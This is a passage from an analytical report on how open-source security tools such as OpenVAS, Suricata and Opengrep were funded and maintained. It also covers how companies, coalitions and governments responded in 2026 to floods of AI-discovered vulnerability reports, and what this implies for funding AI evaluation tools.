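Fyodor (2005) instead kept his related scanner, Nmap, open source. In *Nessus closes source => How to help open source projects*, he asked users to contribute code, bug reports or documentation to the projects they relied on.

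### OpenVAS and the same complaint twelve years later

Nessus 2 kept its open licence, so anyone could continue developing it. Within two weeks, Fendley (2005) pointed readers to two such efforts in *GPL Nessus Forks*. Greenbone, the company behind OpenVAS, says that people created several forks, of which only OpenVAS has remained active.

Even OpenVAS did little in 2006 and 2007 beyond tidying the code. It revived in 2008, when two firms that had worked on Nessus, with support from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, founded Greenbone to develop the scanner commercially. Two other companies joined Greenbone in writing tests. They first had to delete several thousand tests whose licences were unclear or incompatible. Greenbone launched its first devices for business customers in 2010.

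By 2017, Greenbone had much the same complaint as Tenable. Other companies were building its scanner and tests into their products and presenting them as their own, and only a minority contributed anything or followed the licence properly. Greenbone kept all of the code open but stopped including tests for enterprise products in the free collection. It also began giving non-paying users the remaining tests every day instead of after a 14-day delay.

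The German cybersecurity agency, BSI, also became a customer. BSI says federal bodies can buy devices with the fuller set of tests under a framework contract with Greenbone. Government money helped keep the open scanner going, but part of it paid for tests that the public does not get.

Forking a project doesn't remove the incentives that led the original to close its source. Greenbone restricted less than Tenable did, withholding some of the tests but leaving the engine open. It could do this because a vulnerability scanner needs a steady supply of new tests, which a company can sell by subscription.

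### Snort and Suricata

Snort and Suricata both watch network traffic for signs of an attack. Snort belonged to Sourcefire. Kliston's *Open-source Newsbits* reported that on the day Nessus went closed source, the security firm Check Point announced it would buy Sourcefire and keep Snort open source. Snort's users had no say in that deal, which fell through in 2006, or in Cisco's purchase of Sourcefire in 2013.

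The US Department of Homeland Security, the Navy and security vendors funded the Open Information Security Foundation (OISF), which released Suricata in July 2010, according to Dark Reading's *DHS Releases Intrusion Detection Software* (2010). Suricata worked with existing Snort rules, so organisations could try it without rewriting years of work. A new AI evaluation framework would benefit in the same way if it could run tests written for Inspect.

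Companies and public bodies now pay for most of OISF's work through a consortium. Top-level members donate $200,000 a year (OISF). OISF's *Consortium* page lists Amazon Web Services and Proofpoint as the two top-level members. A lower tier includes network companies and ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency. These members use or sell network security, so they depend on Suricata working but don't need to own it.

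Sixteen years after its release, Suricata still has active developers. They published security fixes for two versions in May 2026 and announced that support for the older one would end in July (OISF). In its December 2025 newsletter, OISF said it was hiring and testing a partner programme for organisations that run Suricata in critical systems.

Snort has lasted under company ownership and Suricata under a foundation, so the two projects give little reason to think that a foundation is necessary for survival. The foundation's advantage is that nobody can buy Suricata the way Cisco bought Sourcefire, Snort's owner. Competing vendors may also be more willing to improve a tool that none of them owns.

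### Semgrep and Opengrep

A similar dispute arose over Semgrep, which scans source code for security mistakes. Shortly before Christmas 2024, the company behind it changed its licence policy. Socket reports that the company also moved some of the information in scan results to its paid version. Some people defended the company because competitors had been selling Semgrep's engine under their own names with little acknowledgement.

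Several of those competitors responded in January 2025 by creating a fork called Opengrep. *Endor Labs Forks Semgrep to Opengrep for Static Code Analysis* names Endor Labs and seven other security companies as the fork's founders. The Stack's *Semgrep “rug pull” triggers fork storm* noted that critics had accused some of these companies of being poor open-source citizens themselves.

The founders were fairly frank about their commercial motives. In *Launching Opengrep*, Delbare, whose company Aikido was one of the eight, explained that they were pooling money and programmers to "commoditize" code scanning. They wanted the basic engine to be cheap and shared so that they could compete on other features. NVIDIA and OpenAI may gain from free testing tools for the same reason, but no single company had to pay for all of Opengrep.

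Opengrep has done well so far. After a year, Aikido reported 1.74 million downloads, scans 25% to 74% faster on large collections of code, and ten security companies using it in production. Semgrep has since made some of the same technical changes, so its users may also have benefited from the competition.

If the ten companies include the eight founders, that is not much growth. A better sign is that Codacy, which was not a founder, replaced Semgrep with Opengrep in its own service in February 2026 and kept customers' existing settings (Codacy's *Semgrep to Opengrep migration* (2026)). But a fork can look healthy in its first year because its founders are still angry. Socket questioned whether they would keep paying once their business interests diverged, and it will take several more years to find out.

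### Where the cases agree

The projects that lasted have different owners and different ways of raising money.

| Project | Who controls it | Main regular income | What payers get that others don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | A nonprofit and a company | Support contracts | Help, fixes for old versions, branded certificates |
| Let's Encrypt | A nonprofit with a mixed board | Sponsorships, grants and donations | Little except recognition |
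| OpenVAS | Greenbone | Sales to businesses and governments | Extra tests, devices and support |
| Suricata | A nonprofit foundation | Members' donations | Membership benefits, but not the code itself |

In each of these projects, somebody eventually paid skilled people to do the work as their job. Volunteers helped, sometimes a great deal, but OpenSSL and OpenVAS both struggled until they had full-time staff. Each project also found income that recurs every year, whereas the donations that followed Heartbleed could only cover an emergency.

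OpenVAS has survived even though a company, Greenbone, runs it, and Let's Encrypt has survived while withholding almost nothing from people who don't pay. So neither of two popular explanations for survival, independence from companies and withholding something from people who don't pay, fits all four projects.

A crisis brought OpenSSL funding, but relying on one would be reckless. Attackers could have stolen keys and passwords for two years before the money arrived. XZ Utils users were luckier because a programmer noticed the backdoor before it spread widely.

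### The projects that left no history

These projects are all famous, so they are a biased sample. People write histories of survivors and spectacular failures, but a small tool that loses its only maintainer may leave no record except its last change and a list of unanswered questions.

Studying only the projects that survived can make a feature they share seem more important than it is. Suppose that companies backed 20 forks of security tools and that 4 lasted ten years. Someone who studied only those 4 would find that they all had company backing and might recommend it as the key to survival, even though the other 16 had it too.

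Greenbone's account explains why OpenVAS, a fork of Nessus, survived, but not what the other forks tried, so readers can't tell from it whether those forks lacked money, customers or interest. The Core Infrastructure Initiative had a similarly incomplete view as a funder. Its first census listed more than 170 projects that might be at risk, and it could afford to help only some of them.

The study of 28 robustness tools is a useful corrective to the examples of OpenSSL and Suricata because it started from a list of tools and then checked which were still active. Twenty-two were inactive, which suggests that becoming inactive is normal and that those two projects are exceptions.

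### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like these projects, AI testing tools are widely shared and need constant maintenance, and most of their users pay nothing. But they also differ in ways that affect who might pay for them and whether the tools that were paid for would be worth having.

**Tests become obsolete faster than encryption code.** A well-written encryption routine can stay useful for decades, but a test stops being useful once every new model passes it, and contamination can spoil it sooner. The closest precedent is a vulnerability scanner's plugin collection, which also constantly needs new material, but an old plugin stays useful as long as someone runs the software it checks.

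Greenbone's solution would also be harder to copy for AI tests. Its customers pay for new tests so that they can fix whatever the tests find. If an AI company bought early access to new test questions, it could train its model on them and make the results unreliable. A maintainer could still sell support or hosting, as OpenSSL and Musubi do.

**Running tests is expensive.** Let's Encrypt could offer its service to everyone because one more website cost it less than two cents a year in 2020. If a nonprofit offered free safety audits that each used $500 of computing power, about 6,700 audits would cost as much as Let's Encrypt's 2020 budget. Shared AI tools usually avoid this problem by having users pay for their own runs.

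**There are few frontier developers.** If OpenSSL's 70 support contracts had been the same size, losing one would have cut that income by 1.4%. A test funded equally by five AI companies would lose 20% of its funding if one left, so each company could put much more pressure on the maintainers. But five companies can also agree more easily on who will pay, and each would notice if another stopped.

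This difference matters less for tools that many businesses use. Thousands of companies might pay for help with garak, Promptfoo or Coop, so OpenSSL is a much better guide to the prospects of these tools than to the prospects of a test meant for a handful of advanced models.

**AI companies may fund the tools that test their own models.** A company that funds a public comparison of models might gain a lot if the comparison missed its own model's faults, whereas Amazon gains nothing if Suricata misses an attack on its network. A board like ISRG's, where company employees are a minority, is therefore a better choice for such a comparison than a consortium of the companies under test.

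**Failures in AI safety tests may be harder to trace than Heartbleed.** The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL was easy to trace to a few lines of code, and every company that used them knew it had a problem. If a faulty safety test lets a dangerous model through, people may blame the model, its developer or the user, so the test's maintainers might never get the attention that brought OpenSSL funding.

FIPS may offer one way around several of these difficulties. Companies pay for approved encryption because the government requires its suppliers to use it, and a vendor cannot lower the standard by refusing to sponsor OpenSSL. A government could likewise require an independent test of advanced models and charge developers for it, without letting them choose the tester. Such a requirement would need careful design, though. Marquess complained that the FIPS work distorted OpenSSL's code to meet arbitrary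 requirements and took scarce programmers away from improving the library.

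## How companies and governments responded when AI flooded maintainers with bug reports

By August 2026, the OpenSSL team was getting roughly 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from around nine (Poireault, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, 2026). AI models had made it easy to search other people's code for vulnerabilities, and maintainers had to handle the resulting reports. The companies that sell those models also rely on open-source code. Their response is a recent test of whether large firms will support shared security software when their own products make it more work to maintain.

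### From false reports to real ones

In 2025, maintainers complained mostly about the quality of reports. A chatbot could write a convincing report of a vulnerability that did not exist, and someone had to work out that it was wrong. Projects with a bug bounty, a reward for reporting vulnerabilities, were especially exposed, because people could submit dozens of reports with almost no effort and hope that one earned a reward.

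curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, had run a bounty with the company HackerOne since April 2019. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments on 31 January 2026, and *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) explains the decision as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes the project's threat to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time. Yet Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

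The curl project moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, and soon regretted it. According to *curl security moves again* (2026), the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

By then the reports were becoming more frequent and more accurate. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. About two years earlier, the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week. That rose to around ten a week, with AI slop accounting for the increase, and then to between five and ten a day from the start of 2026. Most of the 2026 reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

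Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, dates the shift to spring 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Tarreau's figures suggest that it began a few months earlier. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, notes that in February Anthropic had already reported more than 500 serious vulnerabilities found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

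Anthropic's Mythos Preview model added to the load on maintainers. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 50 partners used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first couple of months. Anthropic also ran the model on over 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to 15 countries*.

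In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* explains that researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code and reporting the same flaws. Because the list was private, they could not see that someone else had already reported a flaw. Torvalds asked them to read the documentation and write a patch as well, to add something to the AI's work.

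### Why a correct report still takes time

A maintainer first has to reproduce the fault and decide whether an attacker could use it. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), most bugs sent to the security team are ordinary bugs, reported by people who do not know the kernel's threat model, meaning the kinds of attack it is supposed to withstand. Good tools also misclassify findings as vulnerabilities. Tsai records that Stenberg's team examined five reported flaws in curl and confirmed one as a vulnerability. Three others concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was "just a bug".

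If the flaw is real, somebody has to write a fix that does not break programs relying on the old behaviour, and somebody else has to review it. The project may need separate versions of the fix for older releases that people still run. It then has to publish the new releases and a notice, ideally at the same time, because attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs.

Suppose a project gets 70 bug reports in a month. Of these, 21 are duplicates that take half an hour each to recognise, and the other 49 take two hours each to check. Ten of the 49 are real and need 20 more hours each. The total is about 309 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs, whereas nine reports in the same proportions would take about 40 hours. If the tools improved and 20 of the 49 were real, the total would rise to about 509 hours, so better reports can require more staff.

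AI can do some of this work. Many Glasswing partners, for example, use Mythos Preview to write patches. But Anthropic describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck. It rated 6,202 of the 23,019 possible flaws it had found as serious. Independent reviewers had checked 1,752 (28%) of the serious ones at the time of Capacity's report.

### Where the $12.5 million went

On 17 March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money. These are five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind. AWS gave $2.5 million, exactly a fifth of the total, so the five groups may have agreed on equal shares. Equal shares would be a simple way out of the volunteer's dilemma, but would not ensure that the shares are large enough.

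Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* sets goals of helping at least 10,000 critical projects use advanced AI security tools before attackers have them, and preparing at least 100,000 maintainers to use such tools. Spread evenly over 10,000 projects, the $12.5 million in funding would come to $1,250 each, enough for five hours of work at the rate OpenSSL's foundation charged in 2014. Alpha-Omega can reach that many projects with tools and guidance but can pay people at only a few of them. In 2025 it spent over $7 million, about half of it on security engineers at large open-source foundations.

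The new money definitely pays for at least one job, at the Rust Foundation, which supports the programming language Rust. The foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem* introduces Jacob Finkelman, a long-standing contributor, who looks for flaws in important Rust packages and filters out bad reports before they reach a maintainer. The job is full-time but initially lasts only six months.

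The foundation describes grants for PHP (another programming language) and Drupal (a system for running websites) as parallel efforts. The same money probably paid for them, but Alpha-Omega's public summaries don't separate that money from the fund's other income.

Drupal has published the most about its results. Farriss explains in *Introducing the Drupal AI Security Initiative* why the project did not hire one full-time engineer. Drupal does not let engineers approve their own fixes, so a new engineer would have produced findings faster than volunteers could review them. The grant instead pays for part of several people's time: one writes fixes, two review them, one protects the servers that distribute the software, and two coordinate. The reviewers already did this work as volunteers.

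In six weeks, the team resolved ten security issues, compared with the eight it had promised for six months. It also wrote rules for Opengrep, a fork of Semgrep, and used an open-weight model on its own computers to sort about 40,000 old security emails without sending them to an outside company. By the end of October, the initiative had handled 256 advisories, or public notices of vulnerabilities, in five months (Alpha-Omega, 2026). Alpha-Omega describes this as a surge, so the number reflects the size of the problem as well as the team's productivity.

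Alpha-Omega also funded an audit of vLLM, a widely used program for running open-weight AI models. The audit finished in October. Any open-source project may apply to Alpha-Omega, so a testing project such as Inspect could too, but it would have to persuade Alpha-Omega that its code is critical to other software.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, warned in the announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem that AI tools were causing, but said OpenSSF also had people who could help maintainers sort and process reports, the kind of help Drupal bought. Farriss came to a related conclusion after six weeks, arguing that security work needs lasting funding that the community controls. A six-month post can clear a backlog, but the models will keep finding flaws after it ends.

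### Four plans for sharing the repairs

Between May and July 2026, companies announced at least five joint efforts to deal with flaws found by AI, including NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance. Four others, Akrites, Athena, Lightwell and OSERA, serve different groups.

| Programme | Who joins | Who sees unpublished flaws first | Where the fixes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Organisations that contribute engineers and fees | A shared response team, which works with maintainers | To the original project |
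| Athena | Over two dozen companies, led by Chainguard | Presumably Chainguard and its partners | To members before publication; how many go upstream is unclear |
| Lightwell | Customers of IBM and Red Hat | Presumably the two companies' engineers | To customers, with a general promise to work upstream |
| OSERA | Banks and other financial firms | It mainly repairs flaws that are already known | To members first, then upstream or to a public fork |

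The Linux Foundation launched Akrites on 25 June. Linux Foundation (2026) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all missing from NVIDIA's alliance, among the founding members. Each member must supply one to ten engineers and pay a fee that depends on its tier, according to Poireault's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (2026). Engineers may help a project like OpenSSL more than money would, since in 2014 it had paying customers but too few people to do the work.

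When several companies report the same flaw to Akrites, the response team is supposed to merge the reports, check the flaw and bring the maintainer a tested fix. By August, Robinson, who is also Akrites' chief technology officer, had received thousands of reports and estimated that 30% were duplicates. He expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September and planned to publish its software for anyone to use.

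When a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will publish a fix itself. Users of abandoned code need these fixes, and a known team is a safer source than a stranger who offers to help, as Jia Tan did. But someone has to decide when a maintainer counts as inactive. An unpaid programmer who takes three weeks to reply may be on holiday, or may have read the report and disagreed with it.

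Chainguard launched the Athena coalition on 16 June in response to a complaint from banks (*Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*, Poireault, 2026). The company's security chief told Poireault that banks were using advanced models to find vulnerabilities they were not equipped to fix. By then, Athena had processed 20,000 findings and generated 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to BriefGlance's *Chainguard Launches Athena Coalition to Preempt Open Source Vulnerabilities with AI*. The 2,000 figure does not show how many patches maintainers accepted, and getting a patch accepted is much harder than generating one.

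Lightwell is closest to an ordinary commercial service. An engineer at Red Hat told Poireault that it aims to serve the company's business customers when the package versions they use are at risk. It has $5 billion in backing, 400 times the March grants. Red Hat's *Strengthening open source defense layer* emphasises coordination with upstream maintainers. Red Hat has good commercial reasons to want this, because it has to carry any fix that exists only in its own version forward into every later one.

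Financial firms announced OSERA the day after Akrites to maintain the old versions of software that banks often run but the original maintainers no longer repair. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA* (2026) describes a pilot in which Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and two Canadian banks shared the work of repairing four widely used Java frameworks. The fixes first went into a repository that only members could use. If the original project can't take a fix, OSERA keeps it in a public fork.

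Early access is a club good, like the newer tests that Greenbone sells to its customers, and it gives banks a reason to pay. It probably does outsiders little harm when the flaw is already public and affects an old version they could replace. Early access to a secret flaw is more troubling, because a company whose engineer works on the response team could protect its own servers weeks before a hospital learns about the flaw.

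### Can anyone keep an AI-discovered flaw secret?

Akrites' founders call confidentiality "non-negotiable" in *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*. They argue that an undisclosed flaw in a widely used package is in effect a weapon, and that each extra organisation that knows about it makes a leak more likely.

Jonathan Corbet, a veteran writer on the Linux kernel, doubts that keeping AI-discovered flaws secret still makes sense. If a model found the flaw, other people with similar models can find it too, so secrecy may only delay the fix. Torvalds largely agrees. He called handling AI-discovered bugs on a private list a waste of everyone's time, and the kernel's new rules make such reports public.

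Akrites' estimate that 30% of reports were duplicates partly supports both sides. Duplicates were common enough to make Corbet's worry realistic, but about 70% of the reports were not duplicates, so many flaws may stay unknown for a while. The estimate could also understate how often flaws are found more than once, because attackers do not report the flaws they find. A sensible rule might be to keep the secrecy period very short and end it as soon as a second, unconnected person reports the same flaw.

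### Gold Eagle and the Cyber Resilience Act

The US government launched a programme called Gold Eagle in July 2026. It is supposed to become a clearinghouse that receives reports of vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure and gets the flaws patched. Poireault reports that it should involve the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Treasury, the Department of Defense and private companies. The White House promised a speed and scale "never seen before" but said the programme would use existing federal resources, so it seems more likely to bring better coordination than new money for maintainers.

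A government can warn power companies and hospitals faster than a volunteer can. It may also want to keep some flaws secret for its own use, since the Department of Defense conducts cyberattacks as well as defending against them. Maintainers would need a firm promise that Gold Eagle will quickly tell the affected project about any flaw they or others report.

The European Union has instead put legal duties on companies that sell products containing software. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required these manufacturers to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send more detail within 72 hours and submit a final report within 14 days of having a fix. A flaw that a model finds does not trigger this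 duty unless attackers are already exploiting it.

Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to check the components they use, including open-source ones, and repair vulnerabilities for as long as they support the product. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell whoever maintains it and share any fix it has written. This rule is aimed at free riding, where a company repairs its own copy and leaves the original project to find the flaw itself.

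The Act is less strict with people who give software away. Programmers who contribute to a project for non-commercial purposes have no duties under it. An "open-source steward", an organisation such as a foundation that supports software meant for commercial use, must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and meet some reporting duties, but regulators cannot fine it. A nonprofit such as ROOST could plausibly count as a steward if European companies use its tools.

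None of this obliges manufacturers to pay maintainers. It could increase their workload at first, as thousands of companies start asking the same projects for security evidence. OSERA hopes to reduce this duplication for banks by producing one shared set of evidence.

### Compensation or a public benefit?

The companies that funded the March grants also sell the models that produce the reports, so a maintainer could reasonably see the money as partial compensation. If checking each of the 23,019 possible flaws from Anthropic's scan took two hours at $250 an hour, the work would cost about $11.5 million, nearly the whole fund, not counting the cost of fixes. Anthropic arranged some of the checking itself, so maintainers did not face all of that cost, but its scan was only one source of reports.

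Much of the companies' other support consists of their own products. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The donations may include its share of the March grants. Recipients can use the credits to write patches as well as to search for bugs, but not to pay a reviewer's salary. The credits also introduce potential customers to the model.

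The case for the companies is that the flaws already existed. Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have similar models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If so, attackers would soon have found many of the same flaws and would not have reported them. A maintainer may lose a weekend to a fix, but everyone who installs it is safer. Companies have also helped with repairs. *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026) describes Google's CodeMender, which writes fixes. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme pays for experts who help maintainers check reports and finish repairs.

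Both arguments can be right, because most of the people who benefit don't do the work. The companies have a strong case for continuing to search for flaws if they also pay for enough of the repairs. Finding a flaw protects no one until somebody fixes it, and the record of an unfixed flaw could leak.

The published figures on repairs are discouraging so far. Varun Badhwar, who runs the security company Endor Labs, said at Akrites' launch that maintainers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of validated open-source vulnerabilities found in recent months. His company sells help with this problem. Many of the findings were also very new, so the share has probably risen since. Drupal's experience shows that a funded team can do much better than it expected, at least in a project that already had skilled reviewers.

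A few figures, published for each large search, would show whether it had helped.

| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of confirmed flaws with a released upstream fix | Whether findings become repairs that everyone can use |
| Typical time from report to release | Whether maintainers are keeping up |
| Share of users running the fixed version | Whether the repair protects anyone yet |
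| Hours spent by maintainers, and who paid | Whether companies cover the cost of their reports |
| Attacks on each flaw before and after its disclosure | Whether finding it first prevented harm |

Akrites' founders have promised to judge themselves by how widely users install patches. This is the right standard, but it is hard to measure because many organisations run open-source code without telling anyone, and download counts are a poor guide, as they are for testing tools.

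The grants could also be used to test whether funding helps maintainers release fixes faster. Alpha-Omega, which now awards money every quarter and requires public monthly reports, could ask every applicant for the same figures and compare funded projects with similar ones still waiting. If the funded projects released fixes much faster, companies would have good reason to fund more projects. If both groups fell behind at the same rate, the grants would be too small or spent on the wrong part of the work. OpenSSL's code began to improve substantially only ten months after Heartbleed, so a comparison made before early 2027 might miss most of the effect.
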